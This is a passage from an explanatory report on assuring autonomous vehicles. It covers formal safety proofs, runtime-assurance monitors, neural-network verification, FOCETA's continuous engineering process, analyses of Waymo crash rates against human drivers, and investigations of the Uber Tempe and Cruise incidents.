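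The assumptions are strong. Bozga and Sifakis take perception as solved by a separate module, which supplies an annotated map with the position and speed of every relevant obstacle. They also assume that every vehicle follows the policies, so a driver who runs a red light is outside the theorem. Their obstacles are vehicles and traffic signals, and the theorem does not cover pedestrians or cyclists. They list four further conditions and call them mild:

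- Junctions and merging points are far enough apart for a car to see only one at a time.
- The limit of a car's view never moves backwards.
- Speed-limit signs are well separated, and limits never rise on the approach to a junction.
- The autopilot updates often enough, which in their example means at least every 200 milliseconds.

The condition on visibility is the strictest. The car drives as if a stationary vehicle stood at the limit of its view, which is a sensible way to make it slow down in fog. But the proof fails if the view suddenly shortens, for example when the car enters a fog bank or a lorry pulls across its line of sight. The condition on junctions will often fail in dense city streets.

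The theorem also requires a known braking distance for every speed. Li and colleagues found that Apollo stops sooner if it is already braking, so it has no single distance for a given speed. Engineers could always use the longer distance, but this would lengthen the gaps between cars. The gaps are already long, because a following car must always be able to stop before the point where the front car is now. At 20 metres per second and 4 m/s² of braking, the following car must stay at least 50 metres, or 2.5 seconds, behind, compared with the two seconds that driving instructors commonly teach.

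A car that never moves also satisfies the theorem, as would four cars at an all-way stop that wait for one another indefinitely. Bozga and Sifakis let the car that stopped first go first. They assume that no two cars stop at exactly the same moment, but suggest a fixed order of priority to break ties. They report no tests of their autopilot and leave implementing it in a simulator for later.

### A monitor with a trusted fallback

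Runtime assurance lets engineers use a component they cannot verify. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, and illustrated it with sorting. A fast but complicated program sorts a list. A simple check tests whether the result is in order, and if it is not, a slow program that is easy to verify sorts the list again. Sha's practical example was the Boeing 777, whose flight-control system has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

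A moving machine is harder to protect than a list because it cannot start again after a mistake. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, and the fallback brakes at 4 m/s², which stops the car in 50 metres. If sensing, checking and switching take 0.3 seconds, the car travels another 6 metres before the brakes act, so the monitor must start this process at least 56 metres from the lorry. If it starts at 50 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 7 metres per second.

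Engineers therefore define a recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe, and switch before the machine leaves it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested this on a physical vehicle that followed curved paths. The monitor predicted the vehicle's motion over a horizon of 1, 5 or 10 and called in the fallback when it foresaw trouble. The counts below add up runs on three curves with one configuration of the system:

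| Prediction horizon | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 9.46 m |
| 5 | 18 | 14 | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 45 | 0 | 0.94 m |

Looking further ahead prevented every violation but more than doubled the number of interventions. On the gentlest curve, interventions rose from 6 to 28, and each one takes control away from the better-performing controller. The 45 interventions without a violation are also a small sample. Even if they were independent, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 7 per cent would fail.

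Aviation has gone furthest with the idea. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way, and in 2021 it extended the practice to other aircraft. Engineers develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions to conventional standards, which allows the complex function to have lower assurance. The US Air Force has had an example in service since 2014 on its F-16 fighters, where the untrusted component is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness. The system continually predicts the path of an automatic pull-up and compares it with a map of the terrain. It takes control at the last moment when the pull-up would still clear the ground. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

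The F-16's monitor has two advantages over a car's monitor. Mountains do not move, so a stored map contains most of the data the monitor needs, and climbing is nearly always safe. A car's monitor must detect pedestrians and other vehicles as they appear. If it uses the same learned perception as the controller it supervises, it will probably miss a pedestrian that the controller misses. The car's usual fallback, braking to a stop, can be dangerous on a motorway or a level crossing.

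*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses part of this problem by letting the two layers exchange information. The safety layer passes verified facts, such as the location of an obstacle, to a learned driving system, TransFuser++, so that the planner can choose another path instead of being overridden. The experiments were done in simulation, and those in the CARLA simulator used a parked obstacle on a road without traffic, in clear daylight, with injected faults. Laser measurements arrived twice a second, so a car moving at 20 metres per second would cover 10 metres between measurements. In faster traffic, that delay alone would use up a fair part of the time needed to recover.

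Using this design in other machines requires a safe state and a monitor that can detect danger from reliable measurements. A factory robot can usually stop and an electricity grid can disconnect a faulty generator, but a surgical robot may have no single action that is always safe.

### Proving properties of the network itself

Engineers would need less protection around a learned component if they could prove that it behaves correctly. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a program called Reluplex to show that such proofs were possible for small networks. They applied it to networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The advice had been stored in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers had trained 45 networks to replace it. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft,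 and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

Each network has 300 units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. For any fixed combination of units that pass on their input, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. But there are 2<sup>300</sup> possible combinations, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Reluplex reasons about many combinations together and separates them only when necessary.

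A network with two units shows the principle. Its input *x* lies between 0 and 1. The first unit outputs *x*, the second outputs the larger of *x* − 0.5 and 0, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. Engineers want to prove that the result never exceeds 0.6. If they consider each unit separately, they know only that the first output is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the result could be as high as 1. They therefore split the problem into two cases. When the second unit outputs 0, *x* is at most 0.5, and so is the result. Otherwise, the result is *x* − (*x* − 0.5), which is 0.5. This proves the property for every input, including untested ones.

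Katz and colleagues proved that the networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, within a certain range and approaching. They also found a situation in which one network broke another required property. A list of test flights could easily have missed that situation.

Researchers have since compared their programs in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems, with networks ranging from a few hundred parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 138 million. The table lists some of these networks, but a network's inclusion doesn't mean that any program solved every case.

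| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice suits the other aircraft's position |
| Power-grid scheduling | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Equipment limits nearly hold when demand changes |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Small changes in sensor readings have limited effects |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | A tiny change in the pixels does not change the label |
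| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changing one or more pixels does not change the label |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The two vision transformers are tiny, yet the team that proposed them had to make them shallow and narrow because this type of network is so hard to verify. The networks label only about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary images correctly, so even if one were proved to give the same answer after a small change to an image, that answer would often be wrong.

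The properties that researchers can prove also become weaker as the inputs become more complex. An engineer can describe an approaching aircraft with five ranges of numbers, but nobody can describe every image of a pedestrian that way. For images, researchers mostly prove local robustness, which means that a particular image keeps its label when its pixels change slightly, but this doesn't cover images of new pedestrians.

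One set of problems in the competition is closer to what a car needs. Its designers trained a network to generate camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and joined it to a second network that estimates the distance from the image. The combined network takes as input the chosen distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. Programs then try to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance, the quantity the car-following rule depends on. However, the images are only 32 or 64 pixels wide, and the proof covers only images the generator can produce. The designers would have to show separately that real roads look like those images.

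The 2026 competition also exposed a mismatch between most of these programs, which assume exact arithmetic, and the computers that run the networks, which round numbers. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked a claimed counterexample, so one program could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both answers counted as correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) tightened the check, but they concede in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the result in cases very close to the boundary still depends on the software that runs the network. Eleven teams entered, and the organisers still describe the verification of neural networks as "an open problem".

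Progress since 2017 supports using small learned controllers with a few meaningful inputs, in aircraft and power grids as much as in cars. Proofs about perception are much further away. Driving software built on vision-language models typically has billions of parameters, and even a perfect verifier could not check it without a specification of what the network should detect.

### Proofs that take the learned part as given

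Engineers cannot yet prove that perception is correct, so they often assume it is and prove the rest of the system correct on that assumption. This is called relative verification. Bozga and Sifakis's theorem and the proof of the following distance are both examples. The method resembles an ordinary contract between components, in which a supplier promises that a part meets a specification and the buyer designs around that promise. Here, though, nobody has shown that the learned part meets its specification.

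Such a proof is still useful because it removes a whole class of errors. The autopilots in Li and colleagues' 2024 tests made many such errors even though they had the exact positions of other vehicles. A planner with a relative proof should not make these errors. If it did, engineers would know that a stated assumption did not hold or that the program did not match the model in the proof.

The method depends on choosing the assumption well, because a careless one can hide the hardest part of the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. If perception misplaces that vehicle by 5 metres, the error is only 3.3 per cent of the distance, but a sideways error of that size is enough to put the vehicle in the wrong lane. If the vehicle is in the car's own lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s²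 at once, whereas if it is at the roadside, the car can drive on. An assumption that "positions are accurate to within 5 per cent" would therefore be true here but would not guarantee safety. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure sideways errors relative to the lane.

The assumption must also cover false detections, in which the system reports an object that does not exist. A car that brakes hard for an imaginary obstacle may be hit from behind, so engineers cannot make perception safe by having it report every doubtful shape. To reduce both missed and false detections, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose combining the outputs of three separate sensing systems by vote. The benefit depends on how often two of the systems fail together, which a later section discusses.

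A good relative proof gives the perception team a requirement it can measure. For example, "detect pedestrians well" becomes "report every obstacle in this lane within 60 metres, with a distance error of less than 10 per cent". Engineers can test whether the system meets this requirement and calculate what happens if it does not. Bozga and Sifakis's assumption of a correct map is much harder to test because they do not say how much error their policies could tolerate.

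### A continuous process in the FOCETA project

The European project FOCETA (Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy), which began in 2020, tried to combine methods like these in a single process that continues after a system enters service. Engineers write requirements in restricted English, and a program translates them into formal logic. The engineers test the learned components alone and then the whole system in simulation. Once the system is running, monitors record violated requirements and unfamiliar situations. The engineers use these records to revise the requirements, retrain the networks and update the safety case.

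The process partly addresses the problem of software updates. Before replacing a network, engineers can formally check whether the old and new versions give similar outputs for the same inputs, for example by always assigning the same label. But the project's researchers point out that equivalence alone does not transfer any other guarantee to the new network. Two networks may assign the same label to every image even though one is much closer to switching to a different label.

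FOCETA tested its methods on three systems. In the simplest, a simulated car read speed-limit signs with a neural network and adjusted its speed. The network worked despite small patches of snow or scratches on the camera but made mistakes when they covered more of the image. Monitors also found that the car broke the speed rules when a sign lowered the limit and when its speed oscillated around a new limit. Some of these violations came from a fault in the requirements, because one rule required the car never to exceed the current limit, which is impossible if it starts to brake only when it reaches the sign. A second rule therefore allowed a margin for a set time after the car detected a sign.

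The second system was a car that parks itself, much like the robot at the start of *Autonomics*. Engineers broke the goal of avoiding collisions into one requirement for each main part. The learned controller must keep the car within a maximum distance of its path, the emergency brake must stop the car whenever an obstacle is inside a safety distance, and the learned detector must recognise every obstacle inside that distance. This is the kind of textbook decomposition that Sifakis and Harel say does not work for autonomous systems, although a car park is far simpler than an open road.

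The team then used an optimisation program to search for dangerous combinations of weather, light and pedestrians. About 30 per cent of the cases it generated were critical. Because the program was designed to find such cases, this figure is not a failure rate. Specification mining, which infers rules from a system's observed behaviour, was more revealing. In repeated simulations of one scene with two pedestrians, the car hit the second pedestrian only when that pedestrian was a child. No engineer would have written such a rule, and an overall collision count would not have shown it.

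The parking system also had a shield, a form of runtime assurance that overrides the controller when the calculated risk of breaking a safety rule exceeds a threshold. The shield slowed the car earlier and more smoothly than the ordinary emergency brake. However, the team gave the shield the pedestrians' true positions, so the test did not show how well it works when the detector misses a child. The risk calculation is also only as accurate as the shield's model of how people move.

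The third system applies the method outside vehicles, to a pump that controls the depth of anaesthesia. A trained network recommends the next dose, and an anaesthetist makes the final decision. The project could not run clinical studies, so its engineers tested the controller on a simulated patient whose age, weight and sex they could vary. They counted a test as successful if a refined version of the controller gave the same results as the earlier one. Matching results show that the engineers refined the software faithfully, but they are not evidence that the doses are right for a real patient.

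All these results come from simulation, and FOCETA did not measure whether systems developed by its process fail less often than others. The demonstrations show that teams can connect the tools and that doing so uncovers faults that separate tests might miss. Judging whether the full cycle of monitoring, retraining and renewed approval works for a product in daily use requires separate evidence from companies that operate fleets, namely their designs and crash records.

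### How much of the theory was new

Most of the mathematics in these designs is old. The following-distance rule uses school mechanics and induction. Bozga and Sifakis use contracts between components and properties that each step preserves, both of which computer scientists have studied for decades. Recoverable regions come from control theory. Reluplex was a new algorithm, but its inventors built it from existing automated reasoning programs and the simplex method of the 1940s, which is unrelated to Sha's Simplex architecture.

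The hard part was choosing definitions that make a proof possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how easily a reasonable choice can go wrong. Suppose the rules also required a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind. A car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at once. Engineers could no longer treat each neighbouring car separately, and the whole proof would have to change. Finding definitions that avoid such conflicts takes the same kind of skill that engineers have always needed when applying mathematics to a new machine.

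Existing theory is not enough for perception. Mobileye's rules and Bozga and Sifakis's autopilot both start from a description of the scene that a learned component must supply. FOCETA's researchers concede that a network for detecting objects has no natural formal specification, and the entrants in the verification competition mostly prove robustness instead. These teams are capable and have different aims, so the most likely reason they all stop at the same point is a missing concept rather than carelessness. This supports the claim that new theory is needed for components whose task nobody can state precisely. It gives little support to a new foundation for planning, control or switching, where careful use of existing theory has already produced proofs and, in the F-16, a system that saves lives.

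## Crash rates of driverless cars in service

Companies already carry passengers in driverless cars, although nobody has built the foundation that Harel and colleagues call for. If those cars crash much less often than human drivers do, engineers may be able to build trustworthy autonomous systems without that foundation. Waymo has the longest public record. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), it now runs about 4,000 vehicles and sells more than 500,000 rides a week.

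### What the cars have done so far

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo, compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Among eleven crash types, the reduction relative to human drivers was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

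Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, driven to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. The 95 per cent confidence intervals come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human figure as exact.

| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
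|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
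| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but has little control over whether the driver behind hits it. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

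*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the types of crash, which gives a partial check. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include every company that reports crashes. If one type of crash falls faster than crashes as a whole, its share of the total shrinks. In Waymo's figures, intersection collisions make up 39 per cent of expected injury crashes but 8 per cent of actual ones. The mix of crashes across the industry shows the same pattern for intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than people do.

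### How researchers build the human benchmark

Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers requires crash counts and mileage for both, but companies and police count different crashes. Until June 2025, US rules required companies to report almost any contact, while police files mostly contain crashes that someone thought worth reporting. In 41 per cent of the crashes Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Waymo therefore compares injuries and airbag deployments, which can be identified fairly well in both sets of records.

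The US government estimates that people also fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for them. The correction is a national average, and the true figure may differ between cities. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82.

Comparisons can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the right comparison is with the higher human figure. Using the lower one would overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

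The choice of roads matters more. Waymo's benchmark leaves out motorways and gives most weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. The reported reductions of 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix therefore differ far more because of the human benchmarks than because of how well the software drives. Even against Phoenix's benchmark, the lowest of the five, Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is about 66 per cent lower.

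People crash more often late at night, but Waymo could not adjust for the time of day because the records of human mileage are annual averages. The cities where it operates also get little snow.

### Drivers, empty seats and remote staff

The benchmark includes old cars and drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for predicting what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary traffic, but it is less useful for judging the software against a sober, attentive person. Infobae reports a related criticism, that comparing new vehicles full of sensors with the average car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. By Waymo's figures, emergency braking halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, which are about a quarter of all crashes. It would therefore prevent roughly one crash in eight, far too few to explain the whole difference.

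Insurance claims offer another way to test the criticism, because they do not depend on anyone calling the police. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 per cent fewer claims for property damage and no claims for bodily injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in the second study, which covered 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars account for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

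Some insurers want more data before they change their prices. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an association of US insurers, is asking for credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs. Repair costs matter because a car with expensive sensors might have few accidents and still be expensive to insure.

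A driverless car also carries one fewer person, and nobody between rides, which lowers the injury count without making the driving any better. But airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82 per cent, so empty seats can explain only a small part of the reduction.

Remote assistance is harder to account for. In an unusual situation, a Waymo car can request information about its surroundings from a human agent. An outside audit found that the programme follows industry practice, but the crash rate still reflects the combined performance of the cars and staff. Outsiders cannot tell how safe the software would be alone without knowing how often the cars request help and what would have happened without it.

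### Checks by people outside Waymo

Waymo employees designed the comparison, and the company has an interest in the result. Waymo limits the problem by using crash reports filed with the US road-safety regulator and by publishing the data that others need to repeat the calculation, but the mileage figures are its own. It also leaves a crash out of the serious-injury count if it cannot obtain the police report in time. Only three serious-injury crashes are on record, so five more would reduce the improvement from 95 to about 86 per cent.

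Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and discarded incidents that happened on private property, were not crashes, or occurred under manual control. This left 736 crashes. They read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

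The researchers judged that 89 of Waymo's crashes might have been reported, including 64 in cars without a driver. Over about 50 million miles, those 64 amount to 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction is 68 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 60 to 76 if the human rate is treated as exact. Judging crashes from written descriptions is subjective, but the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they counted, for misjudgement to explain the whole difference.

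The imbalance between 89 Waymo crashes and 24 million human ones does not weaken the comparison, although Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that 89 is too few. The large human sample makes the benchmark precise, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the smaller Waymo count. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 such crashes, and chance would practically never reduce that to 64.

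The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one. The IIHS benchmark covers a whole urban area, including its quieter parts, which may explain why it shows a much smaller reduction in San Francisco than Waymo's analysis does. The two analyses also count different crashes. They agree closely on injury crashes in all cities together, for which the IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent.

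Both analyses rely on Waymo's mileage figures, so the IIHS study independently checks the benchmark and the sorting of crashes, but not the distance driven. Infobae quotes a different complaint from Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, that combined figures can serve as publicity and make unusual failures and traffic jams seem less important. He is right that a low average can hide a dangerous weakness, as the simulation tests of Apollo showed.

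### Whether the miles are enough for deaths

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the US average. Waymo's cars were covering about 50 million miles a quarter, so they probably passed that mark in July 2026. But a person died in San Francisco in January 2025 when a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. If every crash that involves a Waymo car counts, this death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, which the fleet could reach in 2027.

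The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, where speeds are lower than on motorways and country roads. Waymo would need to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas, as it does for injuries.

The record of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, because most fatal crashes differ from serious ones mainly by chance. That reasoning is sound for human drivers, but it could fail for a machine that avoids ordinary mistakes and occasionally makes an extraordinary one, such as not recognising a person at all. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Replacing the driver who started the crash with Waymo's software prevented every simulated collision, and replacing the other driver prevented 82 per cent. But human drivers had caused those crashes, so the simulation could not reveal new kinds of crash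 that the software might cause.

Waymo's fleet is much further from showing that it meets Sifakis's target for critical systems, one failure in a hundred million hours. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the fleet has driven for about 11 million hours. To support that target by road experience alone, it would need to drive 7.5 billion miles without a failure, which would take more than 35 years at its recent pace.

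### Whether Waymo's system is end-to-end or hybrid

Sifakis and Harel classed Waymo's cars as purely learning-based in 2023, but Waymo's description of its own system supports a different classification. If the cars were purely learning-based, their crash record would be strong evidence that learning alone is enough.

In December 2025, Waymo described driving software built around one large trained model. One part combines camera, radar and laser data for quick reactions, and a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. Another network uses their output to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. Waymo trains these parts together, as in an end-to-end system, but the model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. The design is therefore a hybrid of joint training and a separate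 check, although Waymo has given few details of how the checking layer works.

The safety process around the software is conventional in form. It includes testing on public roads. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained person behind the wheel. When a test driver took over from the software, Waymo's engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise and counted any resulting collision. They published every real and simulated contact.

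Waymo now divides hazards into those arising from the vehicle's construction, its driving behaviour and the running of the service, and sets criteria that each new release must meet. One of its standards is a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger, a more demanding standard than the average human driver. It also makes a safety case before running cars without a driver on public roads. Sifakis and Harel doubt that engineers can divide up the requirements for an autonomous system in this way, yet Waymo does so and has the best crash record in the industry.

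Waymo's crash record over 271 million miles combines many versions of its software, so it does not measure the safety of the version on the road today. It is better evidence about Waymo's method of approving releases, because the average crash rate would have been higher if Waymo had often approved dangerous versions.

### The case for learning at scale

Other companies give learning a larger role. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021), Jeffrey Hawke and colleagues at the London company Wayve argued that the industry was still relying on decisions from a decade earlier and should build driving around machine learning instead. In early 2024, Tesla told customers that one end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving.

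They argue that engineers who write rules and prepare detailed maps must do more work for every new city, and that each new rule may conflict with an old one. A trained network can improve by learning from more examples, and customers' cars meet rare situations that no team would think to write down. On this view, the long list of hazards that troubles Sifakis and Harel is a reason to collect more data. Language models improved in much the same way, as developers trained larger networks on more text.

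The argument shows how learned driving could become good enough, but not that it has. Tesla's customers must supervise the software, so their crash record reflects the driver and the software combined. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. Like its competitors, it must report crashes to the federal regulator, but Jalopnik notes that, unlike Waymo, it doesn't publish mileage. Teoh and colleagues explain that other companies release no mileage or only very limited figures, and US rules do not require them to publish it.

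Tesla's federal reports therefore give a number of crashes but no reliable rate. Ten crashes would be a poor record over 100,000 miles but a very good one over 100 million. Readers also cannot compare Tesla's count with Waymo's earlier ones, because the regulator raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in the same month that the Austin service began. The IIHS data end in December 2024, before Tesla's service existed. Until Tesla or Wayve publishes driverless miles alongside crashes, there is no comparable safety record to support the view that learning at scale will suffice, though the crash data do not refute it either.

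Waymo's results give that view some support, since much of its software is learned. But its cars also have laser sensors, detailed maps, a checking layer and remote staff, and crash totals cannot show how much each contributes to safety. To find out, Waymo would have to compare the system with and without each part, which it could do safely only in simulation.

### How far the record carries

In the places where Waymo's cars drive, their record is strong evidence against the strong reading of autonomics, which holds that autonomous systems cannot be trusted without new theory. The cars were built without that theory, and over 271 million miles they had more than 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Harel and colleagues object that mileage is weak evidence of how a car will handle untested situations. That objection still holds, but it also applies to every human driver, and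 people trust human drivers largely on their record.

Some evidence suggests that the result holds in other cities. Waymo's injury rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, although the human benchmark varies more than threefold. But these are all American cities with little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's good record in these cities is therefore weak evidence of how safe its cars would be on icy country roads.

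Other companies may not be able to repeat the result. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the study's human benchmark over about a million miles, while those of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, crashed more often over about three-quarters of a million. The distances were short and most of the crashes minor. Still, two well-funded companies got very different results on the same streets under the same regulators, so whatever made the difference was not yet common knowledge in the industry. Waymo publishes its crash data and the outline of its safety process, but a competitor could not rebuild the system from them. A public handbook of the kind Harel and colleagues propose could help, even if it contained no new theory.

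The same comparison is possible for other machines only where people already do the same job and someone records their failures. A hospital could compare a delivery robot with its porters if it logged every collision and trip. A self-balancing electricity grid has no human equivalent, and a single failure could cut off a whole region, so its operator could not wait for enough failures to calculate a rate.

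## Incident investigations and what they say was missing

A low crash rate shows that a fleet seldom fails, but it doesn't explain the failures that do occur. Investigators look for the causes in individual cases, and their findings help to show whether autonomous systems need new theory. If a competent team could have found the fault before release with published methods, the developers failed to apply existing engineering. If no existing method would have found the fault, or if nobody could have stated the requirement that the system violated, some science is missing.

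In most of the major cases, known methods would probably have caught the immediate fault. The best evidence that some of the science is missing comes from failures that recurred after engineers thought they had fixed them.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame.

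The car was driving itself at 45 mph with an Uber employee behind the wheel. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was more than 100 metres away. The software changed its label for her several times but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported from the investigation that Uber's engineers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

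The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber had designed it not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the employee to act. She was looking at her phone until about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

At 45 mph, a car 1.2 seconds from impact is about 24 metres away and needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². Uber's car could not have stopped in time, but immediate hard braking could have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. The car was a modified Volvo that came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched both off.

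The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its test drivers weakly, and failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

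Nearly everything on that list is existing engineering that was not applied. Nobody could have given the software a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, but the car could have avoided the woman without one. A car does not have to know what an object is to avoid hitting it, and engineers already knew how to track an object's position whatever its label. Uber later made the Volvo's safety systems available while its own software was driving. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, when the car would have been about 80 metres away and could have stopped gently. That claim is weak evidence about the new software in general, because Uber's engineers knew exactly which scene it had to handle.

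### The Cruise car that moved after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports Exponent's findings that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before they collided, and that it could not have predicted the accident. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software then failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her,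 and was wrong about the car's own position. As a result, the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor bump because it clears the road. Here the fallback itself caused harm, which can happen with any form of runtime assurance. An STPA like the one done on Continental's automated car could have revealed this danger, because moving off after a collision is plainly unsafe if someone may be under the car. The remedy was also simple, as Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar collision.

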